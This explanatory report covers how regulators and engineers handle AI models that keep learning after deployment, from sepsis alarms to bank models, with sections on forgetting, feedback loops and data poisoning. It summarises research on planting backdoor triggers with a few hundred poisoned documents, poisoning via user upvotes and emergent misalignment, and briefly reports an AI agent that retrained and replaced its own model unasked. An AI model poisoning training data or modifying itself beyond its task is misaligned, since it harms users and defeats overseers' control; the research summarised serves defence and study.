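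Under the narrow interpretation, the maker of a camera that stops a robot when it detects a person would have a reason to lock the model. The locked camera would belong in Part B with other devices that detect people, and the maker could avoid a third-party assessment if suitable harmonised standards existed. Under the broad interpretation, the camera would need that assessment whether or not it kept learning.

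The Commission's official guide has not settled the question. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from the compliance software supplier IBF Solutions, the Commission published the first four draft chapters on 19 October 2026. One covers protection against corruption and parts of the rules on control systems, and the others cover seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. That month, the guide's editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions. The article was last updated on 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation applies. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding, so a maker that wants to be sure of selling its product in January would do well to plan for the broad interpretation.

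### Medical devices in China

China's regulator, the NMPA, bans adaptive learning in use, so a hospital there could not let the sepsis alarm update itself every night. It could use only a locked version or updates that the maker had tested and released.

The maker can still retrain the model. Under the regulator's 2022 guideline for AI devices, an update that comes only from new training data counts as major and needs approval if the model's test performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version's. Comparing with the registered version prevents a maker from avoiding review through a series of small changes. But whether a difference is significant also depends on the number of test cases. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 76% would be significant if each version had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 sepsis cases, but not if each set had only 100.

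### Models that recalibrate themselves at banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. Some of these models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, and British and American supervisors treat those differently.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Lagan reports in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that an April 2026 amendment brought these banks' stress-testing models under the same principles.

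SS1/23 expects banks to test material changes to a model, and it explicitly includes changes that build up over time in "dynamic" models. These models can adapt or recalibrate on their own, for example by automatically recalculating their parameters. Banks should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's draft expectations for banks had a separate clause on models that recalibrate themselves. Some respondents objected that automatically recalculating performance tests would take a great deal of computing and might not be practical for all models, such as those used in algorithmic trading. *PS6/23* (2023) records that the authority then merged the clause into the general one on model changes. It still expects banks to control the risk that many immaterial recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested.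 A bank therefore needn't repeat every test after every recalibration, but it must track how much the model has changed since its last full test.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, warns that self-recalibrating models can quickly and cumulatively exceed the level of risk for which the bank validated them. Banks generally monitored important models more often than others, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The authority judged that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough, and gave six months as an example of an interval between checks that may be too long. A model that recalibrated daily would go through about 180 versions in that time. The slides are not new rules, but they set out the authority's current thinking and show how it is likely to apply its supervisory statement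 SS1/23.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, does not discuss models that recalibrate themselves. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It treats recalibration as something a bank may decide to do when a model performs poorly. It does list the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model. A bank could reasonably infer that a model that changes daily needs more frequent validation, but the guidance sets no interval and has no test for accumulated changes.

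SR 26-2 also constrains banks only weakly. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the systems SR 26-2 excludes.

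### Aviation and industrial safety standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes learning in service from its current guidance on machine learning. The guidance, last revised in 2024, covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. An aircraft maker can retrain such a model later, but the new version is a change to the approved design and needs its own approval. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Neither agency has permanently ruled out learning in flight, but a company that wanted to certify it today would have no established method to follow.

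IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic safety systems in industrial equipment. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how reliable they must be. For levels 2 to 4, its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults and against using software that reconfigures itself while running. Developers can depart from this advice with a good justification. The advice predates most current uses of machine learning and does not mention online learning by name.

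The standard's rules on modification are a bigger obstacle. Before changing a safety system, engineers must analyse how the change could affect safety, then repeat the affected stages of development and testing. This is feasible for a model they retrain every quarter, but a model that updates itself every night would change before anyone had done the analysis, unless the engineers had analysed the whole range of possible updates in advance.

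A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technologies into three classes. Class I technologies can meet existing safety standards. Class II technologies cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that make them acceptably safe. For Class III technologies, no such methods are known. The report does not assign every learning system to one class, so a developer who wanted to use online learning in a safety function would have to show that suitable methods existed for that system. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, TS 22440, that would.

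The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its six stages run from defining the safety requirements of a machine-learning component to testing it in the complete system. AMLAS focuses on models trained offline with labelled data. Developers can repeat the stages each time they retrain a model, so the method suits occasional updates, but it provides no ready-made argument for a model that changes between reviews.

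### Learning as a factor in risk scores

Some general schemes for assessing AI systems consider whether a system learns in service. The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems (2022) has a criterion for whether a model evolves through interaction with data while in operation. The framework does not calculate a score, so it does not set a weight for this criterion. In AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, an agent's ability to modify itself is one of the factors that raise its score. Self-modification here covers more than parameter changes, as it includes an agent rewriting its own instructions or tools.

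Banks covered by SS1/23 must rate each model for importance and complexity, and the rating determines how closely they check it. The suggested factors include data quality, the choice of method and how easily people can interpret the model, but not self-recalibration. However, the Prudential Regulation Authority associates higher risk with models whose results are hard to reproduce, and a model that recalibrates every night fits that description if the bank does not save each version. In 2025 the authority found that some banks had recorded some of their AI models as low complexity, although their own policies required at least a medium rating.

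A single score also combines risks that call for different responses. The sepsis alarm might get the same score because it learns every night or because it is hard to interpret, but only the nightly learning would be a reason to limit and record its updates.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or that alters the intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
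| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | A high-risk system continues to learn after sale | The provider must reduce and counter feedback loops |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex I | A safety function has "self-evolving" behaviour | Compulsory third-party assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III | A learned change could lead to a hazardous situation | The design must prevent the change |
| Chinese medical-device rules | A device would learn while in use | Not allowed |
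| Chinese medical-device rules | Retraining significantly changes performance from the registered version | New approval |
| UK bank supervision, SS1/23 | A material change, including one built up from small recalibrations | The bank tests the model against actual outcomes |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No specific trigger for models that recalibrate themselves | The bank decides when to validate again |
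| EASA guidance | A model would learn after approval | Outside the scope of the guidance |
| IEC 61508 | Any modification of a safety system | Analysis of the effects beforehand, then repeat of the affected stages |
| AMLAS | Developers retrain a model | They repeat the relevant stages of the safety case |

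## Online learning: forgetting, side effects and poisoned data

The nightly sepsis alarm scores each patient. When the outcome arrives five days later, software computes the loss and updates the parameters that will score the next patients. If a locked alarm receives faulty readings, its scores are wrong until staff fix the feed, but an alarm that has trained on those readings may keep giving wrong scores afterwards.

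### From a faulty reading to a faulty model

Suppose the laboratory's analyser starts reporting lactate in different units, so that every reading is nine times too high. The simplified alarm has one parameter, w = 0.2, and a step size of 0.1. A patient whose reading should be x = 2 now has x = 18 and scores 0.97 instead of 0.60. This patient does not develop sepsis, so the gradient is 0.97 × 18, or about 17.5. The update moves w from 0.20 to −1.55, so a higher lactate reading now lowers the risk score.

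Once staff fix the analyser, a patient with a correct reading of 2 scores only 0.04. Bringing w back to about 0.2 would take 12 updates, each on a sepsis patient with that reading. A real alarm has many inputs and averages over 200 patients a night, so one bad case would change it far less. But this fault affects every patient whose blood goes through the analyser.

The label can be wrong even when the reading is right. If a patient goes home, develops sepsis a day later and goes to another hospital, the first hospital's record may show no sepsis. Software that treats a missing outcome as a negative one then trains the alarm to give similar patients low scores. The alarm can also change the label, for example by prompting early treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicted.

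The loss may not reflect the hospital's priorities. Under the usual loss, a score of 0.1 for a patient with sepsis counts as much as a score of 0.9 for a patient without it, although missing sepsis is usually the more dangerous error. Because 190 of each day's 200 patients don't have sepsis, an update can reduce the average loss by lowering everybody's score, which reduces sensitivity. Engineers can give the sepsis cases more weight, but with only 10 a day, each one then has a large influence on the update, even if its label is wrong.

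In the last step, the model starts scoring patients with the new parameters. If software releases each update without a check, the update is first tested on the next day's patients.

### Speed and stability

A small step size limits the damage from bad data, but it also slows the response to real change. A running average, which is about the simplest online learner there is, makes it possible to calculate this trade-off exactly. Suppose the alarm keeps an estimate of the typical lactate reading among patients who develop sepsis, and updates it after each such patient:

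**new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new reading**

This update is a gradient step on half the squared error, with the weight a as the step size. Each new case multiplies the weight of every earlier reading by 1 − a, so n corrupted readings in a row have a combined weight of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ in the estimate. At 10 sepsis cases a day, five days of faulty readings corrupt 50 cases.

| Weight of each new case (a) | Share of the estimate from 50 corrupted cases | Cases needed to get halfway to a new true value | Time needed |
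|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99% | 7 | Under a day |
| 0.01 | About 39% | 69 | 7 days |
| 0.001 | About 5% | 693 | 69 days |

If the true average is 2 and the corrupted readings average 18, the estimate rises to 8.3 at a = 0.01 and to 2.8 at a = 0.001. The error is smaller with the smaller a, but takes ten times as long to fade. One corrupted reading adds the same total error to all later estimates at any value of a, because its weights in those estimates sum to 1. A small a spreads that error over a longer period, which is usually preferable for an alarm with a fixed threshold, since a slight error in a score changes few decisions.

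The best speed depends on how fast conditions change and how soon staff notice a fault. If medical practice shifts over a year and staff usually find a broken feed within a week, the hospital has little reason to choose a = 0.01. An advertising system whose audience's interests change hourly can't wait 693 cases for each adjustment, and its bad recommendations do less harm. In neural networks, the step size, the number of passes over each batch and the amount of old data in the batch together have much the same effect as a.

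### Catastrophic forgetting

Correct data can also damage a model if they cover only part of its work. Suppose the hospital closes its cancer ward for three months. The nightly updates then include no cancer patients, so the loss doesn't rise if the alarm gets worse at scoring them. Their scores still change, because the updates alter parameters that the alarm uses for all patients. When the ward reopens, the alarm may have lost much of what it had learned about cancer patients, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

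*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified language model mathematically. Without measures to counter forgetting, training this model on new text eventually leaves it with only the facts in that text, whatever it knew before. It learns the new facts faster than an untrained model would, and its knowledge of the old ones drops suddenly.

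Real models keep more than that, but they can lose a great deal quickly. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on four versions of the Qwen 2.5 language model, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained a model on 1,000 examples of one narrow task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Before and after each run, the researchers gave the model six general tests covering knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions.

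The models lost an average of 15.4 points on the general tests, about a quarter of their original score. The largest model lost 20.9 points and finished with a lower score than the smallest had started with. This contradicts some earlier research in which larger models forgot less. Riemer and colleagues suspect that few companies notice such losses, because companies rarely retest a model's general abilities after training it for a task.

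### Remedies for forgetting

Replay mixes old cases with the new ones, so the loss rises if the model gets worse on the old cases. Each night, the hospital could train the model on 200 stored patient records, including some from the cancer ward, along with the 200 new ones.

Another remedy penalises changes to important parameters. Engineers first estimate how strongly each parameter affects the model's output, then add a penalty to the loss:

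**total loss = loss on new cases + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²**

Here Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that hardly affect old results can change freely, while the others stay close to their old values. *MSSR* (2026) points out that importance is hard to estimate reliably for billions of weights. This is one reason replay has become the more practical choice for large language models.

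A related method penalises changes in the output directly, so there is no need to calculate each parameter's importance separately. For each training input, it compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to possible outputs, and adds a penalty that grows with the difference. Riemer and colleagues show that, for small changes, this penalty is approximately a weighted sum of squared parameter movements, like the one in the formula.

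They tested the drift penalty and replay separately and together. They didn't have Qwen's original training data, so they replayed ordinary web text instead, with one passage for each new example. The two columns of results use different scales, so a point lost in one is not equivalent to a point gained in the other.

| Training method | Average points lost on general tests | Average points gained on the new task |
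|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak drift penalty (0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Medium drift penalty (0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Strong drift penalty (0.1) | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and medium penalty | About 0 | 1.5 |

Replay cut forgetting by about two-thirds with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Using three or seven times as much web text helped little more. The strong penalty stopped the forgetting but also prevented most of the learning. Replay with a weak penalty looks like the best compromise for an operator who can tolerate a small loss, and replay with a medium penalty suits one who can't.

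Freezing part of a network, the third main remedy, has had disappointing results. All these runs used LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models, yet the models still forgot when no other remedy was used. Even a small adapter can change the whole model's behaviour, because its output is combined with that of the frozen weights. Freezing does make an update easy to reverse, since removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

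Developers disagree about whether text generated by the model itself can replace old training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built from Nemotron 3 Super, whose later-stage training data are public. Jupiter-N's developers mixed some of those data with text that Nemotron 3 Super had generated, and could choose the abilities they most wanted to preserve, such as reasoning. Riemer and colleagues also tried generated text but found it too uniform to make much difference. The quality of the generated text probably matters more than the general method.

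These remedies are harder to apply in a system that never stops learning. Riemer's team trained each model once and measured drift from a fixed starting point. For an alarm that updates every night, the operator must choose which earlier version the penalty uses as its reference. Using the previous night's version can let small changes add up without limit, while using the original version increasingly penalises changes that the hospital needs. Replay has a similar drawback because concept drift makes stored cases outdated. This may be why retraining on all past data did not stop the error from growing in one of the Perth hospital simulations. The operator therefore has to decide what the model should forget and keep checking that decision as conditions change.

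### Side effects in language models

Further training can also change how a language model behaves on subjects the training data don't mention. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes two effects. Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests it would previously have refused. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour across many unrelated subjects. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models of different families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapters. They still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

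*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice and then asked it questions on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding a signal for honesty to the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, partly reversed the damage without retraining. Honesty rose above its original level, but more than 20% of the answers were still misaligned.

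*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment through a particular subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activations. After narrow fine-tuning, 27.7% of the 2,100 evaluated answers were broadly misaligned. When the researchers repeated the training while removing the subspace at every step, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, so the improvement did not come simply from interfering with training. Adding the chosen subspace to a model that had received no narrow training was also enough to make it misaligned.

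Together these results suggest that the bad behaviour draws on something already present in the original model, which fine-tuning strengthens. That would help explain how a small update can have such a broad effect. The results don't yet give operators a ready defence, because they would have to find the right subspace before each kind of training and check that removing it did not block useful learning.

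The damage is also uneven across questions, so a few general ones could easily miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this works for other kinds of training, it could help testers choose questions. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

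Most experiments of this kind use deliberately harmful training data, such as bad advice or insecure code. They show how far the effects of a narrow update can spread, but not how often ordinary updates have such effects. A coding assistant that trains on its users' sessions will get mostly acceptable code and some insecure code. Its operator would still need to test it on other subjects as well as programming, because programming tests could not detect a change in its medical advice, for example.

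An operator may not know that a language model has changed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a September 2026 experiment in which an AI agent maintaining an application retrained and replaced the model that powered both the agent and the application, although nobody had told it to.

### What happened to Tay

Attackers sometimes supply bad training data deliberately to make a model behave as they want. This is called poisoning, and a system that learns from its users gives outsiders a way to do it. The best-known supposed example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

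Many people remember Tay as a chatbot that learned bigotry from its users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay had absorbed abuse as it learned. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London had told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

Much of what Tay posted can be explained without any change to its parameters, because it had a "repeat after me" function that copied what users typed. The Verge searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets for *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and found that many of the worst were such copies. Most of BuzzFeed's examples follow the same pattern.

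Tay gave some offensive replies without being prompted to. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it produced a sentence about Hitler. The sentence could have come from that day's conversations or from the public data Microsoft had used to build the bot. Microsoft told reporters that Tay was learning, and later admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". According to Fortune (2016), the company did not explain what the oversight was.

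It is therefore uncertain whether users changed Tay's parameters at all, which makes the case poor evidence of how easily live data can poison a model. The case does strongly suggest that people will organise to abuse a public system within hours of its release.

### Poisoning through ordinary use

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies an attacker who, like any user, can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker words the prompts so that the model sometimes produces a chosen falsehood, then upvotes those answers. When the developer later trains on user feedback, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to all users. In the experiments, a few hundred interactions were enough to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model more likely to write insecure code.

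To find an upper bound on the effect of poisoning, the researchers inserted the poisoned examples directly, which an ordinary user could not do. These examples made up 10% of a set of 2,000. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an operator who watched only general scores would have missed the problem.

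These were simulations on models with about seven billion parameters, and a single user of a large service would normally supply far less than 10% of its feedback. That small share protects the service only if clean data dilute poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

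Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

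Other attacks do depend on the share of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference whose strength followed the percentage of poisoned examples. Eleven defences applied to the data failed to stop the attack reliably, though audits of the trained model sometimes caught it. The difference may be that clean examples counteract a general preference but rarely contain a trigger phrase, so they do little to weaken the response to one. A lot of honest feedback therefore gives some protection against crude attempts to shift a model's opinions, but operators shouldn't rely on it against hidden triggers.

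When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean data, the attack slowly became less effective. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why. An attacker may therefore have to keep supplying poisoned data to a system that learns online, which is not necessarily difficult. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden manipulation of AI models, warns that outsiders could shift a model gradually through its feedback system without breaking into the developer's computers.

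### Defences against poisoning

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they act. Before training, software can remove suspicious examples. During training, it can favour examples that look reliable or limit the effect of the rest. Afterwards, engineers can use a small set of trusted data to check the model for signs of poisoning or train the bad behaviour out of it. The results on hidden preferences are a strong reason not to rely on filtering alone.

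Limiting the feedback accepted from each account would make the voting attack harder, though an attacker could open more accounts. The sepsis alarm is less exposed than a public chatbot because its labels come from medical records rather than public votes, but someone who could alter those records could still attack it. Developers can also sign each stored version digitally, as *AI Integrity* recommends. Checking the signature would reveal a swapped model file but not poisoned training data, because developers would sign a version trained on that data like any other.

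*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence for systems that learn in stages. The defence compares each new batch of data with earlier batches. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, learning still converges if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total number of batches. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps poisoning every tenth batch indefinitely.

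Such comparisons also make it harder to learn from real change. When the hospital opens its cancer ward, the first patients will differ from earlier ones, and a strict filter would discard the cases the alarm most needs to learn from. The hospital could instead hold unusual batches until somebody has checked where they came from. That would delay some useful updates by a few days, which matters little for an alarm that already waits five days for its labels. The same delay would slow a service that updates every hour much more.

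## When a model's decisions shape the data it learns from

A feedback loop, in which a model's outputs alter the data it later learns from, can also corrupt training data without an attacker or broken equipment. If the sepsis alarm works, doctors treat the patients it flags, some of those patients stay well, and their records then look like false alarms.

Feedback loops arise in two ways. A model's output may change the outcome, as when an alarm prompts treatment. It may also determine which outcomes are observed. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

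### How a correct alarm becomes a false one

The hospital example has so far left out the effect of treatment. Over ten days the alarm scores 2,000 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis if no alarm went off. The alarm flags 80 of them. Doctors treat all 80 and prevent sepsis in 60%, or 48 patients. The hospital then records sepsis in the other 32 and in the 20 patients the alarm missed, so the training data does not distinguish the 48 successfully treated patients from false alarms.

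The sensitivity calculated from these records is 32 out of 52, or 62%, although the alarm still flags 80% of the patients who need it. Better treatment would lower the recorded sensitivity further, to 29% if doctors prevented sepsis in 90% of the flagged patients.

The real false alarms also affect what the next version learns. Suppose the alarm flags another 120 patients who would have stayed well without treatment, and all 200 flagged patients have similar readings. Without treatment, 80 of the 200, or 40%, would develop sepsis. The records contain only 32 cases, or 16%, so a retrained version gives such patients a score of about 0.16. If the alarm threshold is 0.25, the new version does not flag them. Doctors no longer treat them early, and 40% develop sepsis. The next retraining raises the score to 0.40, the alarms resume, and the cycle repeats.

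Other predictions help make themselves true. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower its model rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. Retraining on such loans confirms the original rating, even if it was wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. If the bank's model rates a risky group of applicants as safe, defaults soon appear in the data and retraining can correct the error. But if it rates a safe group as risky, the bank refuses them all and never collects the repayment records that would correct the model. To detect such errors, the bank could approve a few of these applicants at random, a form of exploration common in reinforcement learning.

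The sepsis alarm may have selective labels too. If doctors order blood tests mainly for flagged patients, they may never diagnose some of the cases the alarm misses, and its recorded sensitivity will be too high. Successful treatment makes the figure too low, but the hospital has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how far selective labels can skew a model. In its simplest example, one officer visits one of two areas each day. Software picks the area at random, with probability proportional to the crimes on record there, and the officer adds any crime found that day to the record. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the software eventually sends the officer only to the second area. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of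 visits depends on the starting records and on luck, so collecting more data does not lead the software to treat the areas equally.

The researchers then simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The estimates implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the busier district, but the simulated system eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the error but did not remove it. PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles used at the time, also failed to settle at the correct split in their simulations.

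Ensign and colleagues' remedy was to discard more of the records from the places that officers visit most. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two areas, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the data. In the simulations, both the simple model and PredPol moved close to the correct split. However, the software throws away 82% of the records in this example. The method also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

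### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these loops. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model's parameters, θ, and is written D(θ). Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the current data, but deploying them changes the data again. A model is stable if retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same parameters.

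Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if:

**ε < γ / β**

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change by a given amount. The loss must curve upward around its lowest point, and γ is its minimum curvature. β is the upper limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters or the data change. Retraining settles if each new version shifts the data little enough relative to how strongly the loss curves.

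The sepsis alarm would meet this condition if doctors responded to it gradually. Suppose they ignored the threshold and treated a share of the similar patients equal to those patients' score. At a score of 0.40, they would treat 40% of them, which would lower the sepsis rate from 40% to 30.4%. Retraining would set the score to 0.304, doctors would treat fewer patients, and the rate would rise to 32.7%, then settle at about 32.3% after a few more rounds. Each change in the score changes the next sepsis rate by 0.24 times as much, so ε is 0.24. If the loss is squared error, γ/β is 1.

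With the fixed threshold of 0.25, a tiny change in the score can switch the sepsis rate between 16% and 40%. No value of ε is large enough to bound that change, so the condition fails, and the score swings back and forth indefinitely.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. The loss of a neural network generally lacks the required curvature, so the theorem does not cover most large models. Retraining them may still settle in practice, but an operator can't assume it will.

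Keeping older data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier versions reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. This would not stabilize the alarm with a threshold. If it were trained on the average of all its past records, its score for these patients would hover around 0.25, so some versions would flag them and others would not.

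A stable point can still mean bad outcomes for patients. When the alarm's score settles at 32.3%, about a third of these patients develop sepsis, whereas treating all of them would cut the rate to 16%. Retraining leaves the score unchanged because it already matches the recorded rate, and the loss measures only how well predictions match outcomes, not whether the outcomes are good. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example, in which a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable score might be 30%, which would prompt a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%.

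### Simulations with hospital records

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied false alarms that lead to the outcome they predict. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. They trained models on public hospital records to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them with each later year's data and tested them on the following year's. As a worst case, they relabelled every false alarm as a death.

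The models deteriorated over repeated updates, and the damage depended on choices that engineers control. The threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false-positive rate of 19%, but a threshold with a 9% rate led to better performance in the long run. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because it could fit the false labels more closely. Having doctors overrule a random half of the false alarms protected the model better than raising the threshold to halve their number.

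The most relevant experiment for a system that updates every night compared update schedules on income data. Frequent updates did significantly more harm than rare ones when the model discarded old data as new data arrived, but no more harm when it trained on all the data collected so far. An earlier paper from the same group, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, also found online updates more vulnerable than refitting on all the data.

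Adam and colleagues warn that a model whose decisions shape its training data can seem to hold steady or improve while it gets worse, because the labels used to check it contain its own errors. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its output, can't reveal the problem either.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which correct alarms prevent the outcome. They used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. In one experiment they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and changed the outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival before each retraining. They reset the threshold each time so that the model still caught 90% of deaths.

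Changing the labels on 5% of the correct alarms reduced specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, from 44% to 27% after one retraining. The false labels made dangerous and harmless readings harder to tell apart, so the model had to flag many more survivors to catch 90% of deaths. Averaged over all rounds, the fall was smaller, from 60% to 48%, and performance roughly stabilised after two or three retrainings.

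One model can also make another less accurate. Vaid and colleagues simulated an alarm for kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict death. When the alarm prevented 5% of the cases it caught, the training data lost only 18 of its 1,074 deaths, yet the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. In the version of the study published in 2023, retrained models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one update, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

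A later study of a working system suggests less damage. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted when patients on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration, then used the estimate to simulate retraining. They judged the simulation in which alerts averted 10% of outcomes to be the most realistic. Any single retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

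In Vaid's simulation, half that rate of prevention cut AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. The two studies used different models, patients and outcomes, so the size of the effect at one hospital is weak evidence of its size at another. Colacci and colleagues also relied on only 100 alerts. Their method of measuring how often doctors act, and with what result, is more useful to a hospital than either study's figures.

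A related loop affects models trained on material from the internet, because other models have produced some of that material. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found in experiments on images and language that retraining could make a model both more useful and more biased. If 70% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, for example, a model that labels every unclear case as a woman will push the next dataset above 70%. In the experiments, models whose outputs varied in line with the training data tended to be more stable.

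### Leaving out the labels a model has influenced

The hospital wants its next version to learn that patients like the 200 it flagged have a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment. What the version actually learns depends on which of the ten days' records the hospital uses:

| Records used for retraining | Patients | Recorded sepsis cases | Apparent risk in patients like those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
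| All patients | 2,000 | 52 | 16% |
| Unflagged patients only | 1,800 | 20 | Unknown |
| All except flagged patients who stayed well | 1,832 | 52 | 100% |
| A random 10% for whom the alarm was switched off | 200 | 10 | 40% |

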